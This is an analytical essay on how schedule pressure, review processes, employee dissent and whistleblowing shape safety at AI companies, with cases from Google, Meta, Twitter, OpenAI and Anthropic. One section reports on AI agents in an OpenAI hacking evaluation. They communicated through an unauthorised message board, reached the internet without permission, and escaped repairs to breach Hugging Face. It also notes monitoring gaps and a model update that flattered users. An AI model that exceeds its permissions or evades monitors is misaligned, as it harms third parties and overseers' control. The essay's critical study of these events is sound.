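Testers find fewer problems when they have less time. Suppose they have a 20% chance each week of discovering a particular dangerous ability in a model. The chance that they have missed it is 80% after one week and about 0.3% (0.8^26) after 26 weeks. A company can make up for some of the lost weeks by adding testers or automating their work, but some discoveries depend on testers becoming familiar with the model.

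Setting the launch date before the review ends causes a different problem, because it makes a bad result more disruptive. A reviewer who finds a fault the night before launch has to ask executives to cancel an event, when months earlier they could have asked for a repair.

Researchers have studied a similar question in drug regulation. In 1992 the US Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration deadlines for deciding on new drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter and colleagues, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 28, and the agency disputed some of the data. But Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller analysis in 2012. Reviewers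 at technology companies may feel more pressure than these officials did, because they work for the company whose product they are reviewing.

Reviewers' rank also matters. If they can only advise and the head of the product decides, their objection is one consideration among several. A tight schedule makes this worse by leaving no time to appeal to someone more senior.

Finally, exceptions can become routine. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986, killing seven astronauts. Its booster rockets had rubber seals that were supposed to stay undamaged. In 1981 engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They analysed the damage and concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and the shuttles kept flying. More flights had damaged seals but returned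 safely, and engineers began to treat erosion as expected and acceptable. When some of them objected to launching Challenger in unusually cold weather, they had to argue against years of their own reassuring analyses.

Vaughan found that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. She rejected the popular account that they knowingly risked lives to keep to the flight schedule, and argued that the schedule had gradually changed what they regarded as normal. The same could happen to a software company's review process. If one team skips a test before an urgent launch and nothing bad happens, the next team could ask to skip it too, and after a few launches the shorter review could be the only one anyone remembers.

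### Shorter reviews at Google, OpenAI and Meta

Google sped up its AI reviews after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2023, Nico Grant of The New York Times described an internal presentation that proposed a "green lane" for approving AI products faster and a plan to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March. In April, Grant and Karen Weise reported in *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* that two reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard produced inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the article, Jen Gennai, who ran the review group, removed their recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

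Gennai replied that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether it should go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Bloomberg published similar complaints from staff. Google told Bloomberg that it was still investing in the teams that apply its AI principles.

Nobody disputes that Gennai edited the document, but there is disagreement over whether the reviewers had any say in the launch. If Gennai is right, the decision was no longer theirs because Google had called Bard an experiment. Two years later, Google used the same word to explain why it published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after releasing the model.

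OpenAI's case is closer to a broken promise, because the company had signed the White House commitments ten months before it launched GPT-4o. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the model's tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet a May launch date its leaders had already chosen. One person told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, thought a week had been enough to complete them but agreed that it was not the best way to work.

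OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners" on safety, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. It also pointed out that it had held back some of the model's audio and video features for further work. The Wall Street Journal later reported that a second analysis, after the launch, found GPT-4o more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The results OpenAI published that August rated the model's persuasiveness "medium", barely above "low". OpenAI's framework permitted the release of a medium-risk model, so the published results don't show a breach. But if the Journal was right, the hurried tests missed a problem that a slower check found.

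In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI's staff and outside testers had days to examine a new model, down from months. Criddle spoke to eight people familiar with the process. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. Some testers had less than a week with o3.

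OpenAI responded that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. Automation lets a company run thousands of known test questions overnight, but it helps less with the abilities that took people two months to notice in GPT-4, because someone has to discover a danger before anyone can write an automated test for it.

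Meta's plan to automate up to 90% of its risk reviews went further than shortening a test. A former executive told Allyn and Bond that launching more products faster with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, which is reasonable if it can tell which decisions those are. At about 1,800 reviews a month, it would automate up to 1,620. If even 1% of those were serious cases misclassified as low-risk, about 16 a month would get no human review beforehand. But Meta's experts would have far more time for the remaining 180.

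Meta seems to have used at least part of the gain to cut costs. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that Meta had laid off more than 100 people from its risk review organisation. Meta said the change reflected the maturity of its programme and would let it innovate faster while keeping high compliance standards.

None of these reviews clearly broke an external commitment, mainly because the commitments do not specify how long a review should take. The White House text requires testing before release, and a week of testing satisfies it. A company can therefore keep its commitment while testing so quickly that the commitment loses much of its value.

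### What OpenAI's staff decided before and after the Hugging Face attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 left a much fuller record, because OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models were taking a cybersecurity test at the time. Several groups of staff saw signs of trouble before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board through which agents could communicate, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
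- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using such a message board. On-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.
- On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team opened an incident the next day and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July, CyberScoop reported.
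- The attack on Hugging Face reached its height between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's own data, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, recounts.
- On 19 July another alert led OpenAI to start stopping the evaluation runs. On 20 July its investigators connected their own agents to the attack, and on 21 July the company said so publicly.

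OpenAI therefore took nearly eight weeks from the first sighting, and 23 days from the June alert, to understand what was happening. It has admitted that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it wrote that they "should have".

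The most direct evidence that speed was to blame is a New York Times investigation, republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives by email that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible for the models to come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed, according to a passage reproduced in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). OpenAI responded that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported issues, according to the republished article's summary.

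The reporters saw the emails, so this evidence is stronger than a recollection. The emails show executives citing the schedule as their reason for continuing after somebody had warned them about monitoring. The schedule's link to the attack is less direct, because the model that did most of the damage was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and it had no launch date of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, did become a public product. Executives may also have been in a hurry for reasons other than launches, since research results help a company build its next model.

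Nobody has published the reasoning of the people on call on 27 June. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contains essentially no employee reasoning. The staff may have worried about delay, or they may have misjudged what they saw. AI companies are used to agents cheating on their tasks, and OpenAI described fighting such cheating as "a constant effort" (quoted by Forlini). People who see agents break small rules every week, usually without consequences, could easily assume that one more case was routine. That would be normalisation of deviance, but it is a guess about what the staff were thinking.

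The record better fits another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation is divided keeps information from the people who need it, even when nobody is hiding anything. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board that another team had seen in May, so they saw only a failed service and fixed it.

The outage is also a useful test of whether more time would have helped, because OpenAI stopped its evaluations for about three days and the attack still happened. The security team closed the routes it knew about, but OpenAI acknowledges that it did not yet understand the wider implications, and agents found new ways out within a day or so of restarting. A longer pause spent on the same repairs might have achieved no more. To prevent the attack, someone probably had to ask why agents were communicating at all, and have the authority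 to keep the evaluation paused until there was an answer. A company in less of a hurry is more likely to ask that question, but it may still not ask.

### Software teams that release often and fail less

The best evidence against blaming speed comes from ordinary software. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme now at Google, has surveyed software professionals since 2014 about how often their teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of releases cause a failure that needs immediate repair, and how quickly the team recovers. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, reports the early results. The teams that released most often also tended to have the fewest failures per release and the quickest recoveries. Forsgren, Humble and Kim had expected, as many managers did, that teams would have to trade speed for stability.

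This is because frequent releases are small. An engineer who changes twenty lines can test, understand and undo them, while a team that saves up six months of changes has to search all of them when something breaks. Forsgren, Humble and Kim also looked at approval by an outside body, such as a manager or a change board. Teams that needed such approval were slower and no less likely to release a faulty change, which suggests that adding a reviewer does not automatically make a product safer.

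In DORA's 2024 survey, the best-performing group released 182 times as often as the worst, and 5% of its releases failed, compared with 40% for the worst. But faster groups did not always fail less often. The second-fastest group had failures in 20% of its releases, while the slower group below it had failures in only 10%. These findings are also only associations, based on what people report about their own teams. Good engineering may cause both the speed and the stability, in which case telling a weak team to release more often could do harm.

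DORA's surveys have linked AI use to less stable software delivery. In 2024, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in a team's use of AI went with a 1.5% fall in how much it delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. Its researchers suspected that AI made it easy to write a lot of code at once, so changes grew larger and lost the benefits of small ones. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, about 90% used AI at work. AI use now went with faster delivery, but still with less stability. DORA described AI as an amplifier that helps well-run teams and makes the problems of others worse. If that is right, companies whose AI writes most of their code should gain speed easily, but will need better automated tests and smaller changes to keep their failure rate from rising.

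### Whether reliability results apply to safety and privacy

DORA's figures also show why a result about reliability may not apply to privacy. A team that releases 182 times as often with an eighth of the failure rate still has about 23 times as many failures. This hardly matters for reliability, because the best group recovered 2,293 times as fast as the worst, so its users spent about a hundredth as much time with a broken service. Fast recovery helps much less when personal data leaks. If each failure exposed somebody's address, the faster team would have done about 23 times as much damage. The comparison is crude, since a failure in a small release probably exposes fewer people than one in a large release, but it shows how much the argument for speed depends on being able to undo mistakes.

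Google could not undo the harm caused by the launch of Google Buzz. It released the social network inside Gmail in February 2010 after testing it on its own staff, but skipped the wider trials with outside users that it ran for many other products, the BBC reported. Buzz automatically built each user a list of people to follow from those they emailed most, and could make the list public. Google changed this within four days, which was quick by the standards of software delivery, but some users had already revealed their contacts with ex-spouses, patients or employers, according to the FTC. The agency's first consent order with Google followed. More testing would probably have helped, because outside testers would have had frequent email contacts who weren't their coworkers, including ex-spouses and patients.

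Many privacy failures never appear in figures like DORA's. When Twitter used security phone numbers for advertising, the software worked as its engineers intended and no alarm went off for six years, so Twitter's failure rate for those releases could have been zero. DORA's results suggest that approval by outsiders does little for reliability, but a release gate where reviewers check where data came from might still catch such a fault, because they would be looking for misused data rather than unreliable software.

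Releasing fast is easier to justify when a company can withdraw the product. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, and three days later it began to roll the update back. OpenAI later wrote that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had launched anyway because its measurements and the responses of trial users were favourable. It called this the wrong decision. The quick rollback limited the harm, but came too late for people who had already acted on the model's advice. OpenAI needed to give its testers' judgement more weight, but it didn't obviously need extra weeks of testing, since they had noticed the problem in the time they had.

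A new AI model also differs from the twenty-line change that makes frequent release safe, because engineers can't read through what has changed between two models, and a single release may bring hundreds of new abilities at once. DORA's reasoning would support releasing such a model in stages, to few users and with few permissions at first, but not shortening the tests before a large release. Robinson complained that OpenAI's method of trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The software engineers behind continuous deployment would agree, but would add that they plan for failures they can reverse. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could stop its own agents but could not reverse the theft of another company's credentials.

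### Vague rules, missing monitors and lighter safeguards

Several causes unrelated to launch dates could also explain the attack. OpenAI's rules for handling warnings were apparently unclear. Since the attack, the company has been writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. An on-call engineer who isn't sure they're allowed to stop a run has a good reason to let an expensive evaluation continue, even when there is no deadline.

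Weak tools are a less convincing excuse, because OpenAI already had suitable software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this software on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the attack, which tested how well models could hack. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI made the estimate after studying the attack.

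OpenAI had a reason to use lighter safeguards in research than in its products. An evaluation is meant to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, which is hard to do if the model refuses every harmful request. But this justifies removing the refusals, not the monitoring, because staff can monitor a model without interfering with it. OpenAI also seems to have thought it needed less protection than it did. Its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the incident showed "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models", in a post quoted in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*.

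These causes are partly related to speed. Monitoring every evaluation takes computing power and engineers' time, which a company racing to release its next model also needs for other work. The two employees' emails were about this monitoring gap, and the executives responded by talking about the release date. That exchange is the best reason to think haste helped keep the gap open, though it doesn't show that the executives would have closed it with more time.

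The alleged break-up of OpenAI's preparedness team would have come at the end of July, too late to have caused the attack. The Financial Times reported the break-up, and OpenAI denied it. According to *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI told Engadget that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for repeating the claim that the team had been disbanded, and understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led it.

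Even if OpenAI had moved its risk staff into engineering groups, they might have become more effective. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* includes the argument that a central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, while people who work beside the engineers see problems sooner. Bamberger and Mulligan found something similar in strong privacy offices. The danger is that the engineers' managers, who also have launch dates to meet, could put pressure on the risk staff. OpenAI says the risk staff answer to the head of safety, which should partly protect them from that pressure.

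Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta lost control of tests. In the weeks after the attack, both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reported. All three companies were competing to release stronger models, so the industry's pace could be a common cause. But they were also all testing a new kind of ability in environments built for weaker models, and a slower company would have faced the same problem.

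## What employees achieve by objecting inside the company

Months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives to warn them about weak monitoring, and they say nothing changed. Their emails were internal dissent, meaning objections that stay inside the company. Dissent that succeeds early seldom becomes news, so the known cases overrepresent failures and don't show that dissent is useless. The few successes on record therefore deserve a close look.

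### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for this subject come from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty is an attachment that keeps people from leaving at the first disappointment, which gives voice time to work.

A manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave, so the option to leave can make complaints more effective. It can also make them less effective when leaving is easy, because the people who care most about quality often go first. Hirschman noticed this in Nigeria, where the railways stayed bad even after trucks began to compete with them. The customers who would have complained loudest had moved to trucks, and the railways could bear the loss because the state covered their deficits.

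Both effects should be strong in AI, where a good researcher can quickly find work at a rival. The best are so scarce that bids for them reached hundreds of millions of dollars per person in 2025 (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*), which gives them great leverage over their employers. But suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried about safety and half of them leave. If their replacements are on average as worried as the original staff, the worried share falls from 30% to about 20%. Executives then hear fewer objections even though the company's AI is no safer.

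Employees who leave can also start a competitor. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026), seven OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety. The new company gave safety-minded researchers another place to work and increased the competition OpenAI faced.

Hirschman also considered harms that people can't escape by leaving. Parents who move their child out of a bad public school still have to live in a town full of badly educated people. An employee who thinks AI could kill everyone is in a similar position, and has a reason to stay and argue even when the argument is going poorly. Hirschman saw the danger in this reasoning. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War stayed in the Johnson administration, where colleagues came to treat them as the resident doubters, listened politely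 and discounted what they said.

If Hirschman was right that objections carry more weight when the people making them might leave, the employees with the most influence will be those the company would struggle to replace. They may not be the ones who know most about a particular risk.

### Who is heard and who takes the risk

Interviews with technology workers suggest that people whose job is to raise ethical concerns usually lack this leverage. Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021). They found that organisations commonly dealt with ethical problems only after outside pressure, such as bad press. Practitioners often did this work on top of their official jobs, and it counted for little in their performance reviews.

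Sanna Ali and colleagues drew on about two dozen interviews with AI ethics workers for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023). The workers struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and they found it hard to express ethical harm in the metrics managers used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from colleagues whose trust they had spent months earning. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI dissolved a seven-person team it had set up in 2024 to keep its work true to its mission. The team's leader said the research was wrapping up, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. Ali and colleagues concluded that individuals took a large personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from marginalised groups.

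For *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues looked beyond ethics specialists and large technology companies, surveying 115 software engineers and interviewing 21 across five continents. The engineers' concerns ranged from a single bug to whether their industry should exist. Many had spotted a problem but could not get anyone to fix it. Those who depended on their employer for a visa or could not afford to lose their pay had less freedom to insist. Widder and colleagues therefore thought that training engineers to recognise ethical problems would achieve little unless they also gained the power to act, probably by acting together.

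In a later study, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), Widder interviewed 75 technologists and found that companies and researchers gave more weight to ethical concerns that came with numbers or automated tests than to those based on experience. OpenAI's release of a flattering version of GPT-4o fits this pattern, since the company gave favourable measurements more weight than its testers' unease.

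These studies are small, and people who feel ignored may be more willing to talk to a researcher. The studies explain why an objection might fail, but none of them followed a set of objections to see how many succeeded.

### Twitter's security staff and the FTC order

The clearest success from objecting inside a company came at Twitter. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, five months after it accepted its second consent order, and soon laid off half the staff. The cuts included a six-person team that monitored how advertisers and research partners used Twitter's data, according to *Twitter lawyer to employees fearing a FTC crackdown over privacy violations* (Gallagher and Wagner, 2022).

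On 10 November three of Twitter's chiefs resigned: Lea Kissner, who ran information security, Damien Kieran, who ran privacy, and Marianne Fogarty, who ran compliance. The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022) noted that Twitter owed the FTC a compliance report the next day. A member of the legal team warned colleagues that engineers would now have to certify their own compliance with the FTC's requirements, which would expose them to personal and legal risk. Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told staff that compliance was the company's burden and that they would not go to jail.

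In early December Musk let several outside writers examine Twitter's internal records. He reportedly told staff to give one of them "full access to everything at Twitter" with "No limits at all", according to a February 2024 letter to Congress from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan. Twitter gave the writer a laptop and an internal account, and planned to give the account more privileges than an ordinary employee's. The writer might then have been able to read users' private messages or learn the real names behind accounts. The consent order required Twitter to control access to such information.

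The FTC concluded that Musk had told Twitter employees to do something that would have violated the order. Long-serving security employees saw the problem and put safeguards in place. The writers never got direct access to Twitter's systems, and employees looked things up for them instead.

This is unusually good evidence that dissent changed what a company did. The head of the company had given the opposite instruction, so it is hard to think of another reason for the change, and the FTC's account is based partly on former employees' sworn testimony. According to Newsday, Andrew Sayler, the former director of security engineering, testified that the request to admit people without the usual vetting made him doubt Musk's commitment to security.

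But the FTC had its own reasons to give this account. Khan was answering House Republicans who had accused the agency of harassing Musk, and an example of the order protecting users helped her justify the inquiry. The investigation was still open at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024), and no court has tested the FTC's conclusion.

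The same employees might have failed in a different dispute. A binding order supported their objection, and they apparently controlled the systems that the writers wanted to access. They also found a compromise that required Musk to give up little, since the writers could still do their research. A month earlier, Musk had insisted on a quick launch of Twitter Blue, a paid service that included account verification. According to Fortune (2023), Kissner testified that the usual security and privacy review did not take place. Twitter was under the same order then, but a proper review would have delayed a product that Musk wanted immediately.

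The three chiefs' resignations did not restore the reviews either. Kissner testified that after so many departures, about half of Twitter's security controls had no designated owner, and Kieran said that nobody was responsible for about 37% of its privacy controls. Ernst & Young, the independent assessor, gave up the job in February 2023 because of the departures and a lack of support from the company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.'s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). The resignations had removed the people with the most authority to object, and the success in December came from people who had stayed. But Kissner and Kieran later gave the FTC some of its best evidence about what had gone wrong.

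Twitter, now called X, accused the FTC of bias and asked a court to release it from the order, but lost. In 2026 it petitioned the FTC, arguing that everyone responsible for the old failures had left and that it had since built a "world-class" privacy programme, according to the FTC (2026).

### Protests at Google and OpenAI

Google's staff won a larger victory in 2018 by objecting in large numbers to the company's contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the project and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. A week later it published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

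The protest was probably the main cause, because Google had defended the contract until its employees objected. But the letter reached newspapers within weeks and the press coverage helped, so the pressure on Google was only partly internal. Google still completed the existing contract, and the Pentagon carried on with other suppliers.

The employees had also won a new public commitment from Google, a ban on weapons in its principles. Google removed the ban in February 2025, citing global competition over AI. By then the company had become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, saying they had disrupted its offices.

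In November 2023, OpenAI's employees showed even more power, but they used it against the non-profit board that was supposed to restrain the company. The board had dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had offered jobs to all the employees, and more than 700 of about 770 threatened in a letter to follow Altman there unless the board reinstated him and resigned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

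The OpenAI employees' letter was close to an ideal case of objections carrying more weight because employees could quit. Nearly all of them could leave at once for a well-funded employer, and OpenAI would have been worth little without them. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, so the letter was not the only cause of his return, but it's hard to see how the board could have resisted it.

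The signatories had reasons besides indifference to safety. The board had explained very little, and many employees were about to sell shares at a high price. A law firm's review later concluded that Altman's dismissal came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the departing directors, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The company cited the review in response. Whoever was right, OpenAI had told the public that its board would keep it to its mission, and the employees' revolt removed most of that board. Staff who are relied on to protect a company's commitments may side with the chief executive instead.

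Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive at OpenAI, objected without a large group behind her. She opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations, and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Tech Brew summarised, OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

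The timing looks suspicious, but it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister, and no court or regulator has ruled on her dismissal. In March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely, amid unease among other staff and investors. Beiermeister may have contributed to that decision, though she had lost her job before OpenAI made it.

### The resignations of 2026

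Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, was one of two researchers who resigned publicly within days of each other in February 2026. He posted a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" in the world and constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not name a promise that Anthropic had broken, so the company had nothing specific to correct. Later that month Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause, which suggests the letter had not made it more cautious.

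Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, announced in a New York Times essay that she had resigned over the introduction of advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the adverts and keep them from influencing the chatbot's answers. Hitzig feared that the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". OpenAI stood by its promises and carried on with the advertising. Hitzig was warning about a future breach, so whether she was right depends on what OpenAI does once it relies on advertising income.

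Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, as he had previously at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. His first post had more than 115 million views within a day, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested. That makes it harder to accuse him of exaggerating for profit, though he still owned shares in OpenAI.

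Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. He expected the pressure to race would eventually make companies skip steps in overseeing their models. His resignation is therefore an informed criticism of Anthropic's strategy, but outsiders can learn little from it about whether the company follows its own rules.

Coxon's resignation drew an unusual reaction inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns and stayed. In Hirschman's terms, one person's exit encouraged others to use their voice, although easy exit is supposed to weaken voice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he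 agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

Amodei then published an essay calling for the whole industry to pace its development. Coxon's resignation may have affected the timing, but it can't have given him the idea, because Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism in June. On 4 September, four days before Coxon left, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws had also urged the companies to agree on a pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). President Trump dismissed the calls for a slowdown as a "HOAX". Wright points out that OpenAI and Anthropic went on training more powerful models, although neither needed the government's permission to slow down.

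### A petition that executives signed

Amodei had already signed a staff petition in July. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

Many signatories were frightened. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear reaction. But the petition was hardly a rebellion, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The text did not ask any company to slow down at the time (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), so an executive could consistently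 sign it and continue to approve training runs.

The signatories had a reasonable argument for petitioning the government. They believed competition prevented any single company from slowing down, so a demand to their own employer might only have helped its rivals. Addressing the government also made the petition a poor test of dissent, because it did not ask executives to give up anything on their own.

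It's also difficult to separate the petition's influence from that of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had admitted a week earlier. Altman said the attack had forced OpenAI to pause training. If the two employees who had warned about monitoring are right, OpenAI acted only after the attack and not in response to their emails, much as Rakova's interviewees would have predicted.

Researchers may have had more effect on OpenAI's politics. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Staff told Curi that they had also helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California.

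OpenAI replied that internal debate was good, but that its positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Curi also reports a third explanation from people close to the companies, that executives were adapting to public anger and wanted to shape laws they could no longer prevent. The cancelled donation is the best evidence of the researchers' influence, because it matched a specific complaint. Support for a bill is weaker evidence, because a company might back one for several reasons. The researchers' leverage also had limits, and that week OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

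By November the disagreement was about whether to release the newest models at all. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones (Mills, 2026). Some feared that executives would put profits first.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more time for security. That delay was a real sacrifice, and the employees' objections may have contributed to it, but Anthropic did not say so. The delay came before the article, so the publicity can't have caused it.

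Some of those involved want companies to keep their most capable models internal. That would address an objection to releasing the models, but not the fears of employees who think the models are hard to control even in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

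## Whether whistleblowing improves compliance

Employees whose internal objections fail can take their evidence to a regulator, a lawmaker or the press. They may hope that the company will change its conduct and that other companies will behave better for fear of the same exposure. Economists have tested for both effects, mostly in corporate finance, where companies publish annual accounts and regulators keep records of complaints. There seems to be no comparable study of privacy promises or AI safety pledges, so the evidence on those comes from individual cases.

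### Who reveals corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* They read roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in only 7%. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to the effort needed to find evidence, since employees come across it in their ordinary work while SEC officials have to look for it.

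Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reports fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are most often available in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they allowed for other differences between industries, though healthcare may also employ more people whose profession obliges them to speak up.

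The 17% may be too low. Dyck and colleagues credited whoever started the events that exposed each fraud, so for Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they named the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower. They also couldn't rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists and analysts. A more serious weakness is that the sample contains only frauds that somebody revealed, so it can't show how many others employees knew about and kept to themselves.

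### What accused companies do next

Wilde (2017), in *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting*, studied 317 listed companies whose employees had complained to the US Department of Labor of retaliation between 2003 and 2010, and compared them with similar companies that had no known complaint. After the complaints, the accused companies misreported their finances less and became less aggressive about avoiding tax, and the difference lasted at least two years. Wilde's explanation, in Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*, is that managers take a complaint as a warning that regulators may soon look at them more closely.

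Some of these companies might have improved anyway, because a company is most likely to attract complaints when its conduct is at its worst. The sample also leaves out whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint, as POGO's *Whistleblowing linked to decrease in financial misconduct* notes, and so it misses the employees whose companies listened to them.

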